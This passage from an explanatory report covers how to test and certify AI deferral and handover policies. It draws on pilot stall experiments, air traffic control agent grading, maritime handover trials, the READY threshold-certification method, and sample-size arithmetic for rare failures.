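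The loss of height is more informative. It averaged 1,508 feet in the announced stall and 1,693 feet in the surprise one. If height losses followed a bell curve with the averages and spreads that Landman and colleagues report, about 9% of pilots with only 2,000 feet to spare would have run out of height in the announced stall and 21% in the surprise one. These figures are only a rough guide, because pilots close to the ground might have levelled off sooner, but they show how a 12% greater average height loss can more than double the number of failures.

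The experiment can't fully separate surprise from distraction, because the surprised pilots were also looking away from their instruments. Some of the two-second delay was probably the time they took to look back. This hardly matters for a test of handover, since someone supervising automation may well be looking elsewhere when the alert comes, and the pilots found the distraction realistic.

A more serious limitation is how well practised the pilots were. Many missed steps even when they expected the stall, and Landman and colleagues acknowledge that fully trained pilots might cope better with surprise. The pilots were also flying by hand, with only the throttle automated. Pilots who have been watching a model fly the aircraft may do worse, because they first have to take the controls.

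An announced test is therefore likely to overstate how well people will do. An evaluator who had announced the stall would have reported that 80% of pilots begin correctly, although only 30% did so without warning. The overstatement could also be larger for policies that hand over suddenly than for those that give a gradual warning.

### Instructors as graders in air traffic control

A computer can check a stall recovery against a short procedure, but air traffic control has no equivalent because a controller can keep twenty aircraft apart in many acceptable ways. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) therefore had the people who already grade trainee controllers assess the agents. The work is part of Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing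 Institute.

Machine Basic Training adapts the five-month basic course that new NATS controllers take, whose content follows the UK regulator's requirements. An agent can practise on about 30 exercises in a simulated copy of the training airspace. The final test is three unseen 30-minute exercises. An instructor watches each run and grades safety, controlling, planning and coordination as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved, with written reasons. An assessor then reads the three reports and decides whether the agent is satisfactory in each area. The agent must be satisfactory in every area to pass.

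Such grades are useful only if instructors agree. To check this, at least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 recorded scenarios, a mixture of runs by human trainees and by agents. The average rank correlation between two instructors was 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means an identical ranking. Kendall's $W$, which measures agreement across the whole group, was 0.64. For $m$ raters with an average rank correlation $\bar\rho$,

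$$W = \frac{1+(m-1)\,\bar\rho}{m},$$

which gives 0.65 for seven raters and a correlation of 0.59. The two figures are therefore almost the same result in different forms. Random grades from seven raters would still give a $W$ of about 0.14, so 0.64 is somewhat less impressive than it looks.

A correlation of 0.59 between instructors' grades means a single instructor's grade is fairly noisy, although Carvell and colleagues call the agreement strong. By the standard formula for averaging ratings, the average grades of two separate panels of three instructors would correlate at about 0.81. A test meant to distinguish two similar policies should therefore use several graders for each run. Instructors were about as consistent on the agents as on the trainees, which suggests the scale works for both.

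The researchers tested two prototypes, neither of which learns from data. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm to search for efficient routes.

| Agent and test date | Areas judged satisfactory | Areas judged unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
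| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

The written reasons helped improve Hawk. After the first round, for example, the assessor noted that some aircraft had left the sector at the wrong height. The developers changed the rules, and in the second round every aircraft reached its agreed level.

The safety grades reflect risks that a count of outcomes would have missed. The assessors' comments record no loss of the required separation, which is 5 nautical miles sideways or 1,000 feet vertically. But trainees learn to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if the controller gives no further ones. For example, if two aircraft are converging, a controller might let the lower one climb only to a level 1,000 feet below the other. Hawk failed six times to ensure separation in this way and gave one unsafe instruction. In those runs, a slow reply from a pilot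 or a change in the wind could have led to a conflict.

Machine Basic Training grades the agent alone and doesn't test handing traffic back to a controller. The agents control all the traffic for the full half hour and never defer, and the framework leaves out human factors, spoken communication and radar handovers. A passing grade would therefore provide evidence only about the cases a model handles itself.

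An evaluator could use the same exercises to test handover by running an agent until its policy defers, giving the sector to a licensed controller, and having instructors grade what follows. Falcon's solutions looked less like the techniques that controllers learn, so a controller who inherited its traffic might need longer to understand it. Hawk's more familiar style could therefore lead to better handovers, even if Falcon's routes were shorter.

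### Testbeds that include the human operator

*AIRHILT* (Garib, Kambhampaty and colleagues, 2025) introduces a free simulator that runs on a single workstation and can include pilots and controllers in tests. It combines radio calls, camera images and the positions that aircraft broadcast, and it can feed them to any AI assistant that follows its format. The six families of scenarios include runway conflicts, animals on the runway, in-flight emergencies and aircraft that don't broadcast their position.

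In one scenario, a controller clears an aircraft to land on runway 01 and the pilot reads back "19". The controller misses the mistake and later clears another aircraft to take off from runway 01. The evaluator can replay this with exactly the same timing, or with small, repeatable shifts, while changing only the assistant's decision rule. The assistant grades its warnings by severity and speaks only those above an adjustable level. Lowering that level gives pilots earlier and more frequent warnings, much as lowering coverage gives them more deferrals.

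AIRHILT also records when each component starts and finishes. In early tests on runway conflicts, with ten runs per type of conflict, the first warning came an average of 7.7 seconds after the conflict began. Speech recognition alone took 5.9 seconds. If the pilots had 20 seconds from the start of the conflict to avoid a collision, they would have about 12 left when the warning came. A recovery test timed from the warning would miss this delay, so the evaluator should record both when the conflict began and when the warning came.

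AIRHILT makes a handover trial possible, but Garib and colleagues haven't yet run a controlled study with pilots or controllers. AIRHILT also simplifies how aircraft move and doesn't currently cover mechanical failures, so a team testing the airspeed policy would have to add the sensor fault.

Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) tried a complete handover on a real vessel in *Foundation models on the bridge*. Their system covers the time between an alert and a remote operator taking control. A model that interprets images chooses one cautious manoeuvre from a set of paths over open water, or stops the boat, and the operator can override it with a joystick at any time. In five harbour sessions, the boat encountered a flag warning of divers. The researchers raised the alert by hand, the model chose a path, and the operator took over and docked.

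This early, small study took place on the water instead of in a simulator, and its findings on handover are only qualitative. Operators wanted a constant display of who was in control, found it hard to watch both a map and a camera view, and preferred short messages. The study had few sessions and only one scenario, so these findings are suggestions for a later test.

The approach could still matter for deferral, because a safe manoeuvre after the alert gives the operator more time. However, the model took about 30 seconds to choose one. In the simulator experiment by Veitch and colleagues, people had either 20 or 60 seconds to deal with a critical event, and they did worse with 20. A 30-second delay would use up all 20 seconds. Christensen and colleagues recommend faster models, and several that they tested answered in under 10 seconds.

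### Varying the policy as well as the situation

No published simulator study appears to vary the deferral policy itself, though research on air traffic control may contain one. Existing experiments vary the conditions around the handover. Liang and colleagues, for example, kept the rule that triggered the handover request fixed. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) describes one driving study that compared displays and another that compared time budgets. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) varied how a simulated drone worded its request for help.

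Veitch and colleagues came somewhat closer. Each participant first handled an event that the automation had detected and handed over, then one that the participant had to detect. The first corresponds to a case that a policy defers, and the second to one that it should have deferred but kept. Participants also did worse when they supervised three vessels instead of one, or had no decision support. But they all met the two kinds of event in the same order, so practice could affect any comparison between the two.

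Varying the time budget is not enough, because earlier warnings also bring more false alarms. Suppose an early policy alerts the pilot when two airspeed readings differ by 5 knots and a late policy waits for 15:

| | Early policy | Late policy |
|---|---|---|
| Time budget in a genuine failure | 12 seconds | 6 seconds |
| False alarms per genuine failure | 8 | 1 |

A study that compared budgets of 12 and 6 seconds would probably favour the early policy, because it would measure the benefit of the extra six seconds but not the harm from the seven extra false alarms. To compare the policies fairly, the evaluator would randomly assign each pilot to one policy, run both policies on the same set of flights, and score every flight, including those on which the policy issued no alert.

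### Do simulator results carry over to real work?

People in a simulator know that they can't get hurt. In the stall experiment, surprise averaged 8.4 out of 10, against 1.4 when the stall was announced. But anxiety was only 4.1, not significantly higher than in the announced stall. Landman and colleagues warn that the stress of a real emergency could severely impair recovery.

If pilots perform worse under stress, simulator results are too optimistic. A policy that fails in the simulator will then probably fail in service too, but a pass is harder to interpret. Comparisons between two policies should be more reliable than the absolute figures, because real danger would affect pilots under both. They could still mislead if one policy gives pilots much less time to take over, since a few seconds of confusion would take up a larger share of that time.

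Evidence from driving is moderately encouraging. In their meta-analysis, Zhang and colleagues found that simulator realism had no significant effect on takeover time. Average times were 2.7 seconds in simple simulators, 2.8 in intermediate ones and 2.6 in the most realistic group. But the last group combined 40 studies in moving simulators with only 5 in real cars, so the result mostly shows that simple simulators give similar times to more realistic ones. Tesla drivers on open roads also had a similar spread of transition times to drivers in a matching simulator, but researchers can't stage a real emergency on a public road to check the urgent cases.

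It is easier to verify that a simulator's equipment is realistic than that its users feel realistic fear. Carvell and colleagues replayed instructions from real trainees' exercises in their simulated airspace and compared the flight paths with those from the college's own simulator. In the three test exercises, the differences for 92% to 100% of aircraft were small enough that instructors thought them unlikely to change a conflict. This check only compares one simulator with another, but it shows that the agents faced nearly the same problems as the trainees.

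People also learn what to expect when handovers are repeated. In the meta-analysis, drivers were 1.00 second faster on average the second time they took over, which is a large improvement when the average takeover time is 2.7 seconds. Suppose a driver takes 3.7 seconds the first time and 2.7 seconds on each of the next eight. The average over all nine is 2.8 seconds, which underestimates the first takeover time by nearly a second.

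Practice speeds up takeovers on real roads as well as in simulators. In *Drivers’ Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*, twenty people drove in rush-hour traffic near San Francisco and became faster with experience. Which trials to use therefore depends on how often the policy hands over in service. Later trials are more representative for a driver who takes over every day, but only the first trial is relevant for a pilot who might face one such failure in a career, so evaluators should report it separately. Studies of surprise need many pilots because each provides only one fully unexpected handover.

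That is a problem when experts are scarce. Checking whether instructors agreed on Project Bluebird's 19 scenarios took them at least 66 hours of viewing, not counting the time to write reports. Many handover studies therefore recruit whoever is available. The drone experiment used untrained people. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, tested 41 participants from a university, which is more defensible because the intended users are ordinary drivers.

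Veitch and colleagues compared ship's navigators with video gamers and found that neither group did better overall. This result does not justify replacing experts with volunteers, because with 32 participants split between the two groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The task also suited gamers because it involved controlling a vessel from a screen, whereas a gamer would not know the stall procedure that Landman and colleagues scored.

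A more sensible way to economize is to use experts only where they are essential. Garib and colleagues propose using light simulators to discard weak designs early and keeping the expensive facilities for the final stages. A computer model built by Sun and colleagues could help with this screening. It simulates a driver who misjudges distances, overreacts to fast-approaching objects and acts after a delay. The model adjusts these traits to fit each driver's first actions, and it predicted more of the hazardous takeovers, and predicted them earlier, than a version that didn't adjust. Researchers can run a simulated driver through thousands of handovers, but they still have to test the surviving policies with people to show that they work.

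Airlines can also use their own pilots as experts, since they already train regularly in simulators. NLR designed its training to fit a normal recurrent session and tested it in KLM's simulators. An airline could add one unannounced handover to each pilot's next session and collect hundreds of first responses without booking extra simulator time. The airline would have to vary the failure and its timing, since pilots talk to one another and later ones might expect the handover.

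## Deciding whether a deferral policy passes

Test results can settle whether to use a policy only if evaluators set the limits for passing before they see the results. Otherwise, they can usually find limits that their preferred policy meets. The limits should cover at least team error, error on deferred cases, late answers and human workload, because a policy can improve one of these while making another worse.

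### Setting limits in advance

Suppose the 10,000 cases in the running example are medical scans and a hospital is considering policy B. It sets five limits, then runs the policy on 10,000 new scans and gets the same results as before, with 10 late answers among the 1,000 deferred cases:

| Measure | Limit | Result | Upper 95% bound | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team error | 4.5% | 3.75% | 4.1% | Yes |
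| Deferred-case error | 20% | 15% | 17% | Yes |
| Late answers, as a share of deferred cases | 3% | 1% | 1.7% | Yes |
| Workload, as a share of cases deferred | 11% | 10% | 10.5% | Yes |
| Error on severe cases that the model also misses | 50% | 60% (18 of 30) | 75% | No |

Each limit needs a reason. The hospital accepts a team error of 4.5%, which is lower than the model's error alone (5%) but slightly higher than people's alone (4%), because people read only a tenth of the scans. The workload limit comes from the queue. If 72 scans arrive per hour for each reader, deferring 11% gives each reader about 8 an hour, the rate at which 1.8% of answers were late in the earlier example.

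A policy passes only if the upper bound on its team error is below the limit. If the hospital had required a team error below 4%, the error rate of people alone, B would have failed even though its measured team error was 3.75%. To pass, it would have needed the same error rate on about 16,000 scans.

These tests need no correction for multiple comparisons, because B has to pass all of them. If B's true error exceeds one of the limits, B can pass overall only if that test wrongly passes it, which happens at most 5% of the time. But every extra limit is another chance for a good policy to fail, so the hospital should set limits only on things that would change its decision.

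B fails on the severe cases, so the hospital shouldn't adopt it as it stands. The hospital could have two people read every deferred scan, but that would be a new policy and would need its own test.

### Choosing on one set of cases and testing on another

Trying many thresholds on the same cases makes the best one look better than it is. Suppose 20 policies all have a true team error of 4%, and an evaluator tests each on a separate set of 1,000 cases. The lowest of the 20 measured error rates will be about 2.8% on average, by chance. The effect is smaller but still present when the policies share test cases, as thresholds on one model do.

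*Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition* (2026) shows that a guarantee for a fixed threshold can fail if the evaluator picks the threshold using the same data used to certify it. Choosing the policy on one set of cases, freezing it, and certifying it on another set restores the guarantee, because the policy is already fixed when the second set is used.

If the policy fails, the evaluator needs new test cases for any revised version, even one that changes only the threshold, because the results on the original cases will have influenced the revision.

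### READY, a worked example

READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), which Scale AI published in September 2026, turns this procedure into a general method. Chatrath and colleagues state the choice of policy as an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\pi}\; C(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad R(\pi)\ge Y \quad\text{and, optionally,}\quad \rho(L)\le b.$$

Here $\pi$ is the deferral policy and $C$ is its expected cost per case, including human time. $R$ is reliability, the share of cases that end successfully (1 minus team error), and $Y$ is the target. If every review costs the same, the lowest-cost policy that meets the target sends the fewest cases to people.

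The optional condition limits the worst outcomes. $L$ is the loss on a case, $\rho$ measures how bad the worst losses are, and $b$ is the most the organisation will accept. Conditional value at risk, for example, is the average loss over the worst few per cent of cases. Suppose two policies each make 5 errors in 100 cases. If every error under the first policy costs \$50, its average loss over the worst 5% is \$50. If one error under the second costs \$10,000 and the other four cost \$50 each, its average is \$2,040. Both policies are 95% reliable, so only the optional condition distinguishes them.

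This condition needs a lot of data, since the worst 1% of 375 test cases is about four cases. When there are too few cases, Chatrath and colleagues recommend reporting insufficient evidence instead of relaxing the limit. They did not apply the condition in their own study.

That study tested 16 AI agents on 750 cases of clinical audit, in which someone checks past hospital records against a medical standard. One question is whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searches the record, answers "yes", "no" or one of two kinds of "can't tell", and states its confidence. The policy accepts confident answers and sends the rest to a clinician.

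The researchers randomly split the cases into two halves of 375. On the first half, they chose the threshold for each agent that required the least human review while keeping reliability at or above 81%, 5 points above the 76% target. They then ran the policy on the second half with the same threshold. The policy passed if the lower 95% bound on its reliability was at least 76%. Across a range of targets, 95% of the policies passed with the 5-point margin and only 46% without it, which shows how much choosing a threshold on 375 cases can overstate a policy's reliability.

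Two of the agents were almost equally accurate on the first half but needed different amounts of review:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone, first half | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 60% | 68% |
| Cases sent to review, second half | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy on the answers kept | 78% | 84% |
| Estimated team reliability | 82.8% | 85.6% |
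| Lower 95% bound | 79.7% | 82.6% |

Sonnet 5 needs less review because its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. This is a good reason not to choose an agent by accuracy alone, but the size of the gap is less certain. Each agent's score for how well its confidence ranks its answers has a standard error of about 3 points, so part of the difference could be chance. The gap also depends on the target. At 71%, GPT-5.4 needed 12.5% review and Sonnet 5 needed 12.0%, although GPT-5.4 failed the test there. At 80%, GPT-5.4 needed 59.2% and Sonnet 5 needed 41.6%.

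Two other agents show why a pass should depend on both the lower bound for reliability and the review workload. GLM-5.2 needed review for only 10.9% of cases and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but it failed because the lower bound was 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed only by sending every case to review, because it reported just five different confidence values in the first half and no threshold between them met the target. A limit on workload would have rejected this policy, which is of no use because it automates nothing.

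The definition of success affects how much review is needed, too. When Chatrath and colleagues also required the agent to avoid forbidden shortcuts, such as inferring a diagnosis from a billing code alone, the review needed at the 76% target rose to 46.9% for GPT-5.4 and 41.6% for Sonnet 5. An organisation should therefore define what counts as a correct decision before it sets the target.

### The missing reviewers in READY

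No clinician reviewed the deferred cases in the READY study. Chatrath and colleagues measured the agents' errors on the cases the agents kept. For the human part of the calculation, they assumed that reviewers would get 90% of the deferred cases right, whichever agent deferred them.

The comparison between the two agents changes a lot with that figure:

| Assumed reviewer accuracy | Review needed, GPT-5.4 | Review needed, Sonnet 5 |
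|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

The two agents need almost the same amount of review when reviewers are perfect, but GPT-5.4 needs about two thirds more review than Sonnet 5 when reviewers are right 80% of the time.

Chatrath and colleagues also report the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each frozen policy would still pass. It is 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. These break-even figures are more useful than knowing that the policies passed, because a hospital can compare them with its own clinicians' accuracy on deferred cases.

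*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the 750 cases, provides some evidence on clinicians. Three AI systems produced the reference answers by majority vote, and clinicians checked a sample. The clinicians agreed with the reference on all 46 sampled cases where the systems had been unanimous, but on only 18 of 24 (75%) where the systems had split two to one. Two clinicians who judged the same 25 cases agreed with each other on 80% of them.

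If deferred cases resemble the ones that split the AI systems, 75% may be a better guess than 90%. Sonnet 5's policy would then pass and GPT-5.4's would fail. But with only 24 cases, the 95% interval runs from about 55% to 88%, which includes both break-even figures. Agreement with the reference is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, since the majority of AI systems may have been wrong on some of the six disputed cases. Two of the three voting systems, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also among the 16 the study tested, which may have helped their scores.

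*Introducing READY*, Scale AI's announcement by Xue, Chatrath and Zhu, concludes that reliability can't exceed the reviewers' own accuracy. That was true in this study because no agent reached 90% accuracy on the cases it kept, but it isn't true in general. Under policy B, reviewers get 85% of the deferred cases right, yet the team is right on 96.25% of all cases because the model is right on 97.5% of those it keeps.

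Completing the study would require giving the deferred cases to clinicians and counting their actual successes. READY already has a formula that counts each reviewed case as 1 for a success or 0 for a failure, instead of 0.9. Each agent defers only 111 to 147 of the 375 cases (about 30% to 40%), so such a trial would be feasible.

### How many deferred cases a test needs

Suppose an airline wants evidence that pilots fail on fewer than 1% of handovers, and plans to accept the policy only if the test has no failures. If the true failure rate were exactly 1%, the chance of $n$ independent handovers without a failure would be $0.99^n$. For 95% confidence, this must be at most 5%:

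$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} = 298.07,$$

so the test needs 299 handovers. Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* uses the same calculation for defective products and warns against the common guess that 100 units are enough to check for a 1% defect rate. A policy with a 1% failure rate would get through 100 handovers without a failure 37% of the time.

Drug regulators use a shortcut called the rule of three. If a trial with $n$ patients finds no cases of a side effect, the upper 95% limit on its rate is about $3/n$, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thoroughly investigators looked for harm. For example, an evaluator who records only crashes will miss pilots who recovered too late to be safe.

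All 20 pilots in the experiment by Landman and colleagues recovered from the surprise stall, but the formula implies only that the failure rate for such pilots is probably below 14%.

If each pilot faces four surprise handovers, 299 handovers require 75 pilots. This assumes that one pilot's four results are independent, but a pilot who misreads the instruments once is more likely to do so again. If $m$ is the number of handovers per pilot and $\rho$ is the correlation between one pilot's results, the required number grows by a factor of roughly $1+(m-1)\rho$:

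| Correlation | Factor | Handovers needed | Pilots needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 299 | 75 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 479 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 748 | 187 |
| 1 | 4 | 1,196 | 299 |

In the last row, each pilot either always succeeds or always fails, so three of each pilot's four handovers add no information. The airline would also need 299 pilots if it counted only each pilot's first, fully unexpected handover.

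A test that allows no failures also often fails good policies. A policy with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass only 22% of the time. Even at 0.1%, it would fail about one time in four. STAT T&E COE (2013), a US military centre for test planning, says a popular rule for reliability tests fails acceptable systems because it ignores this risk. Allowing some failures reduces the risk but requires a larger test, with 473 handovers if one failure is allowed and 628 if two are.

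The closer the true error rate is to the limit, the more cases a test needs. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many are needed for a model's own accepted answers, and the same arithmetic applies to human decisions. To have an 80% chance of showing that an error rate is below 10%, an evaluator needs 179 cases if the true rate is 5%. Certifying 50 groups separately, such as hospitals, takes 450 cases per group, because the evaluator must guard against a false pass in any of them. If the true rate is 9%, it takes 13,407 cases per group, so a hospital that expects a 9% error rate on deferred cases shouldn't plan to prove that the rate is below 10%.

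### Very rare failures

Tests with people can't directly show that a failure is very rare:

| Failure rate to rule out | Handovers without failure | Pilots, at four independent handovers each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 75 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 749 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 7,489 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 750,000 |

An airline might manage the second row over several years of recurrent training. No simulator programme could manage the fourth.

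A claim about failures per flight is easier to support than a claim about failures per handover. In the earlier airspeed example, the policy hands over once in 50,000 flights, a rate the airline can estimate from flight records. If pilots fail on fewer than 1% of these handovers, they lead to failure on fewer than 1 in 5 million flights. The simulator test only has to establish that pilots fail on fewer than 1% of handovers. But the result applies only to handovers like those in the test, and it leaves out flights on which the model should have handed over but didn't.

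Other evidence can reduce the number of tests needed. NASA (2010) tabulates how a system with high initial assurance needs far fewer failure-free tests. Suppose an airline is 80% sure that the failure rate is 0.1% and otherwise believes it is 2%. After 100 handovers without a failure, it should be about 96% sure of the lower rate. The reduction in testing comes entirely from the initial 80%, so it is only as reliable as the evidence for that figure. That evidence may be strong for a component with years of test data, but it will usually be weak for pilots facing a new kind of handover.

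### Testing from cheap to costly

Since trials and simulators are expensive, an evaluator should first run the tests that need nobody's time. Each stage has its own reason to reject a policy before paying for the next:

| Stage | New human work | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Risk–coverage curve | None, if the test cases have labels | The model's errors on kept cases already exceed the team error limit |
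| Past records | Little or none | People's recorded error on the deferred cases is too high |
| Trial | Reviewers for some hours or days | Error, lateness or workload exceeds its limit once people receive real handovers |
| Simulator | Trained operators | More people fail to recover in time than the plan allows |
| Monitored use | The normal workforce | Results in service exceed a limit |

At the first stage, the evaluator assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. If the team would still miss its target, better reviewers can't make the policy pass. *One Score, Two Decisions* gives a similar check that needs only the model's overall accuracy. Accuracy on the cases the model keeps can't exceed its overall accuracy divided by coverage. The best of eight small language models named the right disease first for 4.6% of patients with extremely rare diseases, so at 10% coverage it could be right on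 at most 46% of the cases it kept, however good its confidence scores were.

At the second stage, the evaluator calculates how much human error the policy can tolerate. With coverage $c$ and selective risk $r$, the highest deferred-case error that still meets the team error limit is

$$d_{\max} = \frac{\text{limit} - c\,r}{1-c}.$$

To meet the hospital's limit of 4.5%, deferred-case error can be at most 27% for policy A and 22.5% for policy B. Replaying recorded answers gives 30% for A and 15% for B, so the hospital rejects A without testing it on people. B goes on to the trial, where its deferred-case error can rise by at most 5 points before it exceeds the hospital's separate 20% limit.

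The simulator is necessary only where people have little time or a mistake could injure someone. A content moderation team can skip it, and may not need a trial either if the estimate from records is well within the limits. Handing control to a pilot requires every stage. If the plan allows no failures in 299 handovers, the first failure ends the test, and the airline can use the remaining simulator time to find the cause.

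Monitored use should begin with a small share of the cases. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) recommends a similar progression for AI agents, from pilot to scale, with monitoring to confirm that each agent should keep its authorisation. During monitored use, people need to check a random sample of the cases the model did not defer, because otherwise nobody would discover its errors on them.

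Monitoring should also cover the reviewers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns software that AI models write and test, proposes planting known faults and measuring how many the reviewers catch. It also recommends tracking queue length and comparing the median review time with the time available. A low catch rate is a reason to stop even if nobody has complained. A hospital could plant old scans with confirmed diagnoses among the deferred ones.

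### When a result goes out of date

A pass applies to one combination of model, threshold, people, screen and cases. Chatrath and colleagues distinguish changes that need only a new calculation from those that need new runs of the agent. Adding the people gives a fuller list:

| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| A new target or a new price for human time | Recalculate from the existing results, and use new test cases if this leads to a different policy |
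| A new definition of a correct decision | Score the saved decisions again, if the records contain enough detail |
| New staff, training or shift lengths | Repeat the human tests on the deferred cases |
| A new screen or handover message | Repeat the human tests with the new design |
| A new model or threshold | Start again from the curve |
| A new kind of case | Start again from the curve |

The hospital can reuse the model's half of the calculation after a change of staff, and usually after a change of screen, but the human half needs to be measured again. Even a new handover message needs to be tested with people, because the deferral notices described earlier were followed by better decisions in one experiment and more missed disease in another.

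A new model changes much more, even if it is better. It will keep some cases that the old one deferred, and those may be the ones people found easy. If the remaining deferred cases are harder, deferred-case error will rise even if the staff and screen stay the same. The old threshold may also defer a different share of cases, because 80% confidence from one model may not mean the same as 80% from another.

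Informal changes to the rule also create a new policy. Suppose a hospital tells the model to answer uncertain cases itself whenever more than 20 scans are waiting. The original test contains no evidence about the model's answers on those cases unless the evaluator recorded them. *Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition* describes a similar case, in which a system that should decline to answer keeps collecting data instead. The original calibration does not cover the modified system and would not reveal the problem.

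Some changes are unplanned, such as a shift in the patients who arrive or a gradual decline in the reviewers' attention. READY leaves the design of monitoring and the triggers for a new test to future work. A simple approach would be to check 200 deferred cases each month against a reliable diagnosis and retest if the error reaches 20%. If policy B's deferred-case error is still 15%, that would happen in only about 3% of months. The check would often miss a rise to 17%, but B would still be within the hospital's limits.
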